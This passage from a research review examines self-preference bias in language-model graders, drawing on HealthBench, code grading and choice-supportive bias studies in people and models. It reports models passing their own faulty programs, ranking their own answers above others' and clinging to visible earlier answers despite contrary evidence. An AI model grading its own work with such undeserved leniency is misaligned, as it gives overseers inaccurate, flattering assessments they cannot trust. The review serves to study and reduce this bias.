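The labels "objective" and "subjective" may also matter less than how hard a criterion is to check. Many HealthBench criteria are quite specific, for example whether the answer mentions that iron supplements can upset the stomach. A grader can settle that by reading. To settle a unit test, it has to work out what the program would do, and it may make the same mistake as when it wrote the program. The test leaves less room for interpretation but takes much more work. (The prompts differ too, since graders had to explain each verdict on HealthBench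 but not on IFEval.)

### Which medical criteria attract self-preference

HealthBench also allows a comparison within a single benchmark. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 verdicts on 400 conversations to estimate whether particular kinds of criteria make a grader more lenient towards its own answers. Four themes increased this leniency, measured as the odds ratio for passing the grader's own failures compared with other models' failures. Relative to criteria without a theme, the ratio was 6.5 times as high for communication, 2.2 for emergency referrals, 2.1 for global health and 1.5 for complex responses. For example, a grader that is impartial on criteria without a theme and passes 20% of other models' failures on emergency referrals would pass about 35% of its own.

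Pombal and colleagues conclude that subjective topics are particularly susceptible to self-preference, but their evidence for this is weak. The interval for communication runs from 1.1 to about 38, and they warn that their method makes intervals somewhat too narrow. Themes are also a poor guide to subjectivity, since it is often easier to check whether an answer sends the patient to hospital than whether its medical claims are accurate.

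HealthBench also sorts criteria by the quality they concern, such as accuracy, completeness, communication quality or instruction-following. This grouping is a better test of whether subjective criteria attract more self-preference, and it showed no clear difference. Relative to accuracy, the extra odds were 0.97 for communication quality and 0.95 for instruction-following, and both intervals include 1. Instruction-following criteria, the most checkable kind, attracted little self-preference, as expected, but so did criteria on communication quality.

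### The effect on scores

Leaderboard readers need to know how much self-grading changes a model's score. For each grader and generator, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the vote's score from the grader's score, then subtracted the grader's average difference across all generators. By this measure, self-grading raised GPT-5's score by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B's by 10.9 on HealthBench's 100-point scale.

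Only part of Gemma's bonus is self-preference. Six other lenient graders also overrated its answers, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference accounts for closer to 7 points. GPT-5's bonus is stronger evidence of self-preference, because the other four strict graders scored its answers within 2 points of the vote.

Self-preference bonuses can change a ranking. By the vote, GPT-5 scores 71.2 and Gemma 3 4B scores 47.7. When Gemma 3 4B is the grader and its general leniency is removed, the two tie at about 58.6, because Gemma overrates itself by 10.9 points and underrates GPT-5 by 12.5. GPT-5's bonus wouldn't change its position, since it leads the next model by 8 points. But four lower-ranked models score between 57 and 61, and a 4-point bonus could move one of them from last to first among the four.

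*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eleven models that read images. Each model graded every model's conversations. After adjustment for the grader's leniency and the graded model's quality, all eleven favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model favoured itself most, by 12.9 points. The same adjustment to the HealthBench scores gives an average self-preference of 1.4 points, with eight of the twelve models favouring themselves.

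### Eight models rank medical answers

HealthBench criteria are chosen and weighted in advance, so a grader has little influence over what matters. A grader has more freedom when it ranks whole answers. In a study by Ansari and colleagues, each of eight medical graders scored the answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. It then ranked them by overall clinical judgment, and the ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

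The main measure is the average rank an answer receives from the other seven graders minus the rank it receives from the model that wrote it. This keeps the answer fixed and changes the grader, as Awuni and colleagues recommend. The first two columns below are calculated from the published results.

| Grader | Rank it gave itself | Rank from the others | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
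| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The last column makes the same comparison with rubric scores, which can contradict the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. It may be a strict grader that gives everyone low scores, which would affect the scores but not the ranks. Unlike the HealthBench matrix, this column doesn't correct for strictness, so scores and ranks could disagree here even if the grader treats its own answers the same way in both.

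The study also had graders rank answers on overall quality alone, with no criteria in the prompt. The average bias was 1.26 places on 100 questions, almost the same as the 1.22 with criteria on all 620. Ansari and colleagues take this to mean that rubric design doesn't effectively control self-preference. That goes too far, because their five broad criteria leave nearly as much to interpretation as "overall quality" does, and the graders could ignore them when ranking. We can't infer from this result how dozens of specific yes-or-no criteria would affect the bias.

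In simulated consultations, each model played the clinician in 200 conversations with a patient played by another model. Self-preference was weaker there, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change as the conversations grew longer. A consultation is arguably more open-ended than the answer to a single question, so here too, more openness didn't bring more self-preference. Revealing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Medical specialty made no clear difference.

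The study's main weakness is that it has no reference standard for answer quality, because the physicians' review is unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right to rank its own answers near the top, and the other seven graders may have been wrong. The rank bias shows that models rank their own answers higher than other graders do, but not how much of the difference is undeserved.

### Other comparisons of closed and open tasks

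*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had two models grade maths, programming and essay answers written in different styles. Style barely affected the programming grades, slightly affected the maths grades, mainly when the language was informal, and strongly affected the essay grades. The study didn't measure self-preference, but if self-preference were only a preference for the grader's own style, it should follow the same pattern. Pombal and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so something other than style probably explains most of the self-preference on code.

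A comparison by Żatuchin fits the idea that shared beliefs matter more to self-preference than shared style. In the product, research-paper and film descriptions, each model's text and the human text presented the same item from the same facts, and the models' preference for their own text was too small to detect. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered factual questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The models' preference for their own passages was 14.8 points there. A model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the model may prefer it simply because it agrees with the content. The evidence is thin, because the experiment covered only four older models and they preferred related models' passages about as strongly as their own.

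Guey and Bougault found no clear self-preference in a test that used the same IFEval instructions as Pombal and colleagues. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, then decided in the same conversation whether to accept a correction that a program had confirmed. Models rejected 15.3% of corrections to their own drafts, while models that hadn't written the draft rejected 20.4%. The interval for the difference, −12.9 to 2.7 points, includes zero. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Pombal and colleagues, because a proposed correction points to the fault, whereas a grader has to find it unaided. The comparison between the drafting models and the outside models is rough, because the outside models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%.

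In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), an OpenAI model (5.6 Luna) and an Anthropic model (Sonnet 5) graded each other's answers and their own against a written rubric. Adjusted for each grader's leniency and the quality of each model's answers, their scores for their own answers were about half a point lower out of 100. A test of only two models is weak evidence that rubrics remove self-preference.

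### Beside the weak-grading control

The results from Pombal and colleagues seem to contradict those from Roytburg and colleagues. After controlling for weak grading, Roytburg and colleagues found an average self-preference of 2 to 7 points on maths, code and exam questions, and 5 to 11 points on translation, chat and truthfulness. Pombal and colleagues, using rubrics, found 11 points on code and almost none on HealthBench. Weak grading can't explain the disagreement, because both studies subtract the grader's leniency towards other models' failures or divide by it. The check by Pombal and colleagues on tests that two models both failed is also similar to the swap that Roytburg and colleagues used.

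The choice between ratio and gap explains the size of GPT-5's figure, but not the disagreement, since the gaps also differ.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the reference verdicts. On open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used a panel of outside models, which can create apparent self-preference if the panel undervalues a grader's style. The HealthBench vote included models from the graders' own families, which hides self-preference. These errors bias the two studies' open-ended results in opposite directions but don't affect the results on code.

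The format of the grading may matter even more. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees a correct solution beside its own wrong one, which can help it notice the mistake. When it marks a program alone, nothing prompts it to recheck its own reasoning. On open-ended tasks, a pairwise comparison lets the grader decide which qualities count most, and a rubric doesn't. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which had 21 graders compare answers on 87 qualities, found that this freedom is important. Even when graders disagreed about which answer was better overall, they agreed 86% of the time on which one had more of a given quality. They differed in how much weight they gave each quality. So pairwise grading could reduce self-preference on code and increase it on chat, with rubrics doing the opposite. However, on IFEval, where the criteria are objective, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference with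 pairwise comparisons than with rubrics, which counts against this account.

Other differences depend on the model. All three Gemma 3 models had a larger gap on HealthBench than on code, and Gemma-2-9B still showed far more self-preference on chat than on maths or code after the control. The Gemma pattern is more credible because two studies with different methods found it. The Qwen models show no consistent pattern in either study. The Llama results conflict, since Llama-3.1-8B showed more self-preference on open-ended tasks after the control, while both Llama 4 models showed more on code.

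Llama 4 Scout is the only grader that both studies tested. Roytburg and colleagues used it only on reading comprehension with an answer key. After the control, it still favoured its own wrong answers by 6.5 points, measured across 2,146 such answers. In the other study, which used rubrics, it favoured itself by 11 points on code and 3 on IFEval, but was 6 points harsher on itself on HealthBench. At least for this model, self-preference on verifiable tasks appears under both methods.

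## Choice-supportive bias in people and in language models

Most of the experiments so far hid the author's name from the grader. When a model reviews its own draft, however, the conversation shows the draft as something it has already said. Psychologists have studied the human version of this situation since the 1950s. Choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to judge an option more favourably because they chose it. If models do the same, they could be more lenient in self-critique than blind grading suggests.

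Some research on people is also relevant to the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks, because it tests whether they rate themselves more favorably when the standards are vague.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, let them choose between two they had rated about the same, and then asked for new ratings. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists replicated this result many times and usually explained it by cognitive dissonance. On this account, people feel discomfort at giving up the rejected item's good points, and they relieve it by deciding that the item wasn't so good after all.

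Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the design can produce this result even if nobody's tastes change. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same rating are rarely liked equally. Suppose someone rates a toaster and a kettle both 7 out of 10, but over many ratings would average 7.4 for the toaster and 6.6 for the kettle. They will probably choose the toaster. When they rate both again, the scores will tend towards 7.4 and 6.6, so the items seem to have moved 0.8 points apart. The choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings didn't show. Graders' votes for their own answers raise the same problem.

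Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed the argument using simulated participants with fixed tastes. Chosen items were still rated higher than rejected ones in the second ratings, and the effect was larger for hard choices than for easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts.

Real people show the artefact too. Chen and Risen had a control group rate everything twice before choosing, so the choice couldn't affect either rating. The ratings of the items that people later chose and rejected still moved apart. In their first experiment, the usual order of rating, choosing and rating again produced no clear effect beyond this. When they made the choice more important, the extra effect was of borderline significance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's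 mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though a narrower version holds. The problem with Brehm's design remains, because the control group's results don't depend on the proof.

One way to avoid the flaw is to have people choose without knowing the options. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be there. The participants then saw pairs of nonsense symbols, which they were told were destinations shown too briefly to see, and pressed a button to choose one from each pair. They then learned which destination they had "chosen". Their ratings of the chosen destinations rose, while those of the rejected ones didn't change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither set of ratings changed. So choosing can alter a preference, at least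 when people believe that the choice was theirs.

However, the effect is modest. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that avoided the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 studies had found an effect of 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, also concluded from studies without the flaw that the effect is real. As with self-preference in models, a proper control removed much of the original effect, but not all of it.

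### Choices that people wrongly believe they made

Choosing also affects how people remember their options. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson had people choose between options with good and bad features, then asked which option each feature belonged to. People tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad features to the one they had rejected.

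Choice-supportive bias depends more on which option people believe they chose than on which one they actually chose. In *Memory Attributions for Choices* (2007), Henkel and Mather gave some participants a false reminder of which option they had picked. These participants' memories then favoured the option they wrongly thought they had chosen.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness" in which Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking for reasons. Some people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Johansson (2013) found that people who did this later liked the rejected face more.

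An experimenter can deceive a model in the same way by placing text in the conversation as if the model had written it. Some studies have done this to measure self-attribution bias, in which a model rates a text more favourably because the conversation presents it as the model's own.

Choices between goods, holidays or faces are matters of taste. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* argues that people make such choices without good access to their own reasons, and so infer their preferences from their past choices. If so, people probably rely less on past choices when they have better evidence, such as a sum they can check.

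### Vague standards and firm evidence

In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989), Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg asked students to compare themselves with their peers on various traits. The students rated themselves more favourably on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as being sophisticated, than on narrow ones, such as being punctual. A vague trait lets people choose a definition that suits them. One person can count reading a lot as sophistication, while another can count knowing about wine.

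In another of their experiments, students who listed their own criteria before rating themselves gave ratings as flattering as before, but students who had to use someone else's list rated themselves lower. Using someone else's list resembles grading by rubric. On HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria, Pombal and colleagues found almost no self-preference on average. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, where models could weigh broad criteria as they liked, all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did.

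In the review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda argues more generally that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to justify it in a way that would persuade a neutral observer. They search memory selectively and choose convenient rules of inference, but they give up the conclusion if the evidence doesn't let them make a reasonable case for it.

This predicts more bias on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones. But evidence limits a judge's bias only if the judge can see what it implies, so a programmer who misses a subtle bug is nearly as free to be biased as someone judging an essay.

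People show choice-supportive bias on questions with a right answer when the evidence is unclear. In a 2007 experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, people watched a field of moving dots, made a two-way choice about its direction, and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were biased towards the side they had chosen.

### Showing a model its earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stick to an answer because they gave it. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered a question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and could change its answer in a second turn. In half the conditions the conversation still showed the first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Psychologists can't hide a first answer from people this way,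 because people remember what they said.

The second turn also mentioned a fictional adviser model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no answer. The combinations made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it only if the adviser disagreed, and then in 39.2% of cases. When the answer was hidden, Gemma changed it 85.0% of the time if the adviser disagreed, almost never if the adviser agreed, and, the averages imply, about 12% of the time if there was no advice. About four-fifths of the overall difference therefore comes from Gemma resisting contrary advice more often when it could see its answer. Without advice, seeing the answer made Gemma about 12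 percentage points less likely to change it.

Even those 12 points could have a cause other than bias. Language models generate words partly at random, so a model that is unsure may give 16.8 once and 25.3 the next time. Showing the model its first answer could simply stop this variation.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability that Gemma assigned to each option, adjusted to match its accuracy as closely as possible. When Gemma's answer was hidden and it got no advice, its average confidence in that answer hardly changed between turns. When it could see the answer, its confidence rose by 21 points, although it had received no new information.

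The other models large enough to follow the advice behaved similarly. Seeing the first answer lowered the rate at which models changed their answers by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. A small DeepSeek model failed to use the advice sensibly, so Kumaran and colleagues didn't analyse it further.

These figures measure reluctance to change, and they pool right and wrong first answers. Gemma was right about three-quarters of the time, so keeping its first answer was often correct. The harmful propensity that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured counts only wrong answers, so it is a better guide to undeserved leniency.

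### Why models also give in too easily

The same models were too sensitive to disagreement. Suppose a model has confidence $c$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $r$ picks the other option. Its new confidence should be

$$c' = \frac{(1-r)\,c}{(1-r)\,c + r\,(1-c)}.$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A fall that large would take the model in this example from 80% to 37%, so it would switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

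Disagreement from an adviser can nearly eliminate the bias. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones.

This may help explain why Guey and Bougault found that models resisted corrections to their own drafts no more than corrections to other models' drafts, since a proposed correction is a form of disagreement. In ordinary self-critique nobody disagrees with the model, so choice-supportive bias could matter more there.

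### What happened when the answer was another model's

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, as the last row of this table shows.

| Experiment | Changed when visible | Changed when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview, real cities | 18.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities | 17.2% | 33.2% |
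| Gemma 3 12B, answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

This resembles Sharot and colleagues' finding that a computer's choice didn't change people's preferences. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning alone might have made Gemma more likely to change the answer. Still, the effect vanished so completely that ownership probably explains much of it.

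The result also helps distinguish choice-supportive bias from anchoring, a pull towards any answer or number already seen. For example, a grader that would have given an essay 7 out of 10 may give it 5 after learning that another reviewer gave it 3. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites evidence that reference scores influence model graders in this way. If anchoring explained Gemma's behaviour, another model's answer should have had a similar pull.

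Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model might praise a weak poem because the user says they are proud of it. In self-critique, sycophancy often works against choice-supportive bias, because a sycophantic model drops a good answer when the user doubts it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, since sycophancy should make a model overreact to agreement as well as to disagreement.

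Self-preference is broader than any of these, because a grader can favour its own work without knowing the work is its own or having chosen anything. A grader can also favour related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models scored finished, simulated conversations between customers and service agents. Compared with the other three graders, Llama 3.3 70B scored conversations handled by a Llama agent 0.27 standard deviations higher and those handled by GPT-5 0.22 lower. It had no earlier verdict of its own to support.

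### Easy checks and hard checks

In another control, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time but its own right answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was checking the answer against the question.

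A further control tested whether models rely more on anything written in the conversation than on what they learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so Gemma had every fact it needed. The bias persisted, at 17.2% compared with 33.2%. This 16.0-point difference between visible and hidden answers was down from 19.4 points with real cities, so most of the original difference remained. The paper's text describes the bias as about as large as with real cities, but a figure caption describes it as significantly smaller.

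These controls suggest that ease of checking matters more than having the facts. Checking whether a number is even requires looking only at its last digit. To check an answer about an invented city, Gemma had to find the right entry among 400, and it answered only 76% of these questions correctly. It could easily have missed a mistake even though the right latitude was in the prompt. This fits Kunda's account, in which evidence limits bias only when the judge can see what it implies.

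But neither control was designed to test the effect of ease of checking, and they measure different things. The even-number task measures how often Gemma dropped a wrong answer it hadn't given. The invented-city task compares how Gemma treated its own answers, most of which were right, when they were visible and when they were hidden. Gemma also kept about a quarter of the planted wrong answers on a task it could do perfectly, although the adviser may have supported some of them. A proper test would plant wrong answers in questions of varying difficulty and attribute the same answers sometimes to the model and sometimes to another model.

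Every question in the study had a right answer. Besides latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues used trivia questions with four options, and Gemma got 40.5% of them right. The statistical model they fitted to those results included the effect of seeing the first answer, and it also predicted Gemma's behaviour on multiple-choice maths problems well. So the bias occurs on verifiable tasks, but the study can't show whether it is stronger on essays. The title of a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), again links models' confidence to commitment.

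### Choices with no right answer

Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), studied choices that are matters of judgment. A model chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. The researchers then told the model which candidate had won and asked it to interpret the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Because the researchers assigned the neutral traits at random, an unbiased model's interpretations should score about the same on average for both candidates.

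Most of the 19 models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits more favourably, and all of them interpreted the rejected candidate's traits negatively. The same happened with choices about health care, public policy, personal tastes and life decisions. In the hiring task, 284 people, most of them with university degrees, averaged 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a larger difference than many of the models showed.

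Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. The model presumably chose the candidate whose good and bad traits it preferred overall. A trait such as working quickly can look like efficiency in a strong candidate and carelessness in a weak one, so the model might have interpreted the neutral traits the same way without making a choice. A blind or random choice would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

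The researchers got better evidence by changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the prompt. The chosen candidate's score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and the rejected candidate's fell from −1.6 to −2.3, which widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.8 points. An existing preference for one candidate can't easily explain this increase, since the candidates were of the same kind in both versions. The result suggests that ownership adds to the bias, as it did with latitudes, but that most of the gap doesn't depend on the words "by you".

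The study also included a memory task modelled on Henkel and Mather's. Models chose between five pairs of options with ten features each, then said which option each feature belonged to. Unlike interpretations of neutral traits, these answers could be verified, and the correct ones were still in the conversation. Most of the 17 models tested were more accurate at matching good features to the options they had chosen than to the ones they had rejected. The bias was usually smaller in larger models, and some, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant bias. The GPT models also tended to assign bad features to their chosen options, which looks more like a tendency to assign all features to the chosen option than a tendency to remember it favorably.

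### The two tasks side by side

The same research group later ran both tasks on four models. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports each model's results before any attempt to correct the bias. The recall gap is the model's accuracy on good features of chosen options minus its accuracy on good features of rejected ones. The last three columns give the scores for neutral traits.

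| Model | Recall gap | Chosen option | Rejected option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.1 points | 1.76 | −2.54 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 points | 2.30 | −3.00 | 5.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0 points | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.7 points | 2.07 | −3.30 | 5.37 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest bias on the recall task and the largest on the interpretation task. GPT-4o was much less biased than GPT-4o-mini in recall but more biased in interpretation. So a model that is nearly unbiased when it can look up the answer can still be biased when there is no answer to look up. Of the studies of choice-supportive bias in models, this one most directly supports the idea that bias grows with room for interpretation.

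The support is still limited. The two scales aren't comparable, so the table can't show that any one model is more biased on the open-ended task. Qwen3-235B had little bias on either task. The interpretation scores may also include an existing preference for the chosen option, for the reason given above. The recall task is also very easy to check, because the answer is in the conversation. Judging a program by reading it has a right answer too, but the model can't look it up there.

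### Training a model to ignore its choice

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by further training. Their method, reasoning dependency generation, produces examples in which the judgment depends on the facts rather than on the choice. In one type of example, the model evaluates the same feature, such as a modular design, in both a chosen and a rejected option, to teach it that the feature is worth the same in each. In the other type, the model has to answer from the stated facts, for instance by matching features to options.

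Each model trained on 2,000 examples of the paired type and 500 of the factual type. On average across the four models, the bias fell by 81.5% in the recall task and 94.3% in the interpretation task. GPT-4o-mini's gap between chosen and rejected options fell from 4.30 points to 0.23. In recall, the training slightly overcorrected the model, which was 6.8 points more accurate on the good features of rejected options. Scores on a test of social biases such as ageism hardly changed, which suggests the training didn't make those biases worse.

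Used alone, the paired examples reduced the bias by 88.2% in interpretation but increased it by 20.5% in recall. The factual examples alone reduced it by 38.8% in interpretation and 54.2% in recall. The training sets differed in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the bias has partly different causes in the two tasks. A remedy that works on open-ended judgments could therefore fail on verifiable ones.

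Prompting had similarly mixed results. On average, asking the models to reason step by step cut the bias in interpretation by 88.2% but roughly doubled it in recall. The average for recall is misleading because it comes mostly from Qwen3-235B, whose initial bias was so small that a moderate increase counts as 511%. For GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step reasoning halved the bias in recall.

The training examples, like the tests, ask about lists of good, bad and neutral features of chosen and rejected options, so the models may have learned to handle that format in particular. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models also became stricter about their own essays, programs or maths answers. Judging those involves more than choosing between listed options, because the model wrote the text itself and may have made a mistake it can't detect.

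## Why models favour their own work

A grader could favour its own answer because it recognises the writing, prefers text it can easily predict, repeats the mistake that produced the answer, or can see from the conversation that the answer is its own. These causes can act together, but they probably don't all affect verifiable and open-ended tasks in the same way. Recognition and a preference for predictable text depend on wording, so they should matter most where wording can sway the grade. Repeated mistakes should have the most effect on tasks where an answer can be clearly wrong.

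### Recognising its own writing

On the recognition account, a grader rates its own text higher because it can tell that it wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries of 2,000 news articles from two collections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared their own summaries with those written by people and by the other models. In separate prompts, each model had to pick the better summary and the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries apart from human ones but not from those of the other models.

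All three models were worse at recognising their own summaries when they saw one summary at a time, as a rubric grader does. GPT-4 rarely labelled any summary as its own, even those it had written, while the other two labelled too many as theirs.

Before special training, GPT-3.5 already tended to prefer the summaries it was most confident it had written (a correlation of about 0.4). Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them, and training on one of the two news collections carried over to the other.

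However, the two prompts have nearly the same format, so the training may have taught the models to point to their own summary whatever the question. To check for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated properties of the text, such as its length and number of vowels. Those models fell on the same line, but they would also do so if training made a model answer both questions in the same way. For example, if a model learns to always pick the longer summary, and its own is longer in 70% of pairs, it will score 70% on both recognition and preference without recognising its own writing.

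A more direct test changed the labels but not the summaries, and the results were mixed. On one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that recognition causes preference. When Roytburg and colleagues retested these summaries, they found no self-preference.

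Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied whether models recognise their own answers to questions with an answer key. Models read a long passage, chose one of four options and gave a short reason. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's. When the grader's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, saying it had written an answer and voting for that answer correlated at 0.63.

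Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in each grader's answer with synonyms. The graders favoured their own wrong answers less often, and Mistral-Small's rate fell from 73% to 66%. Human raters judged the edited answers as good as the originals. The same edits had much less effect on graders comparing two other models' answers, so the change seems to involve self-preference.

It is less clear that recognition was responsible. Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the edit and 7% after, but still favoured its wrong answers in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B identified its own answers 76% of the time and favoured its wrong ones about as often as Mistral-Small did. In a smaller test on code, another model rewrote Llama-3.3-70B's faulty programs in a different style. Llama's share of correct verdicts in comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 23% to 55%, although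 it recognised its own programs no less often. This result seems to rest on only about 22 programs, but it suggests that style can affect a verdict without the grader identifying the author.

In the rubric study, self-recognition was most strongly linked to self-preference on code. Pombal and colleagues asked nine graders whether they had written each answer, then grouped each grader's own failures by whether it had claimed the answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-to-others ratio was 1.88 for programs the grader claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't. The corresponding ratios were 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval, and 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench.

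These figures don't show whether the grader's approval or its claim of authorship came first. A grader may pass a faulty program because it missed the mistake, and then say it wrote the program because it found nothing wrong with it.

If graders favour their own work because they recognise its style, self-preference should be stronger on essays and long chat answers than on short functions, because longer prose gives the grader more to recognise. The code results suggest the opposite. Graders that favour work they recognise as their own should also be more lenient towards it than towards work by related models, but gpt-oss-120B was even more lenient towards GPT-5's programs than towards its own.

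### Liking predictable text

A grader may favour its own text without recognising it, simply because it finds the text easy to predict. A language model gives a probability to each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, based on the text before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

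where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of one quarter, it is 4. A model usually writes words that it considers likely, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight graders with people's votes on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The difference, 52 percentage points, is the paper's measure of GPT-4's self-preference.

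That figure could be far too high. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so many votes against it may have been close calls or mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's reply is really better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and people identify the better reply 90% of the time. They will vote for GPT-4 in 820 cases, of which 810 are correct, and against it in 180 cases, of which 90 are correct. A perfect grader would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, so it would appear to have a bias of 49 points.

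The evidence on perplexity comes from six older open models. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity, then compared each grader's choices with people's. Four of the six models favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. For those four, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the replies was the grader's own, as would be expected if self-preference were only a preference for predictable text.

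However, one of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own replies, so favouring predictable text doesn't always lead to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable replies, but the dataset contained none of their own replies.

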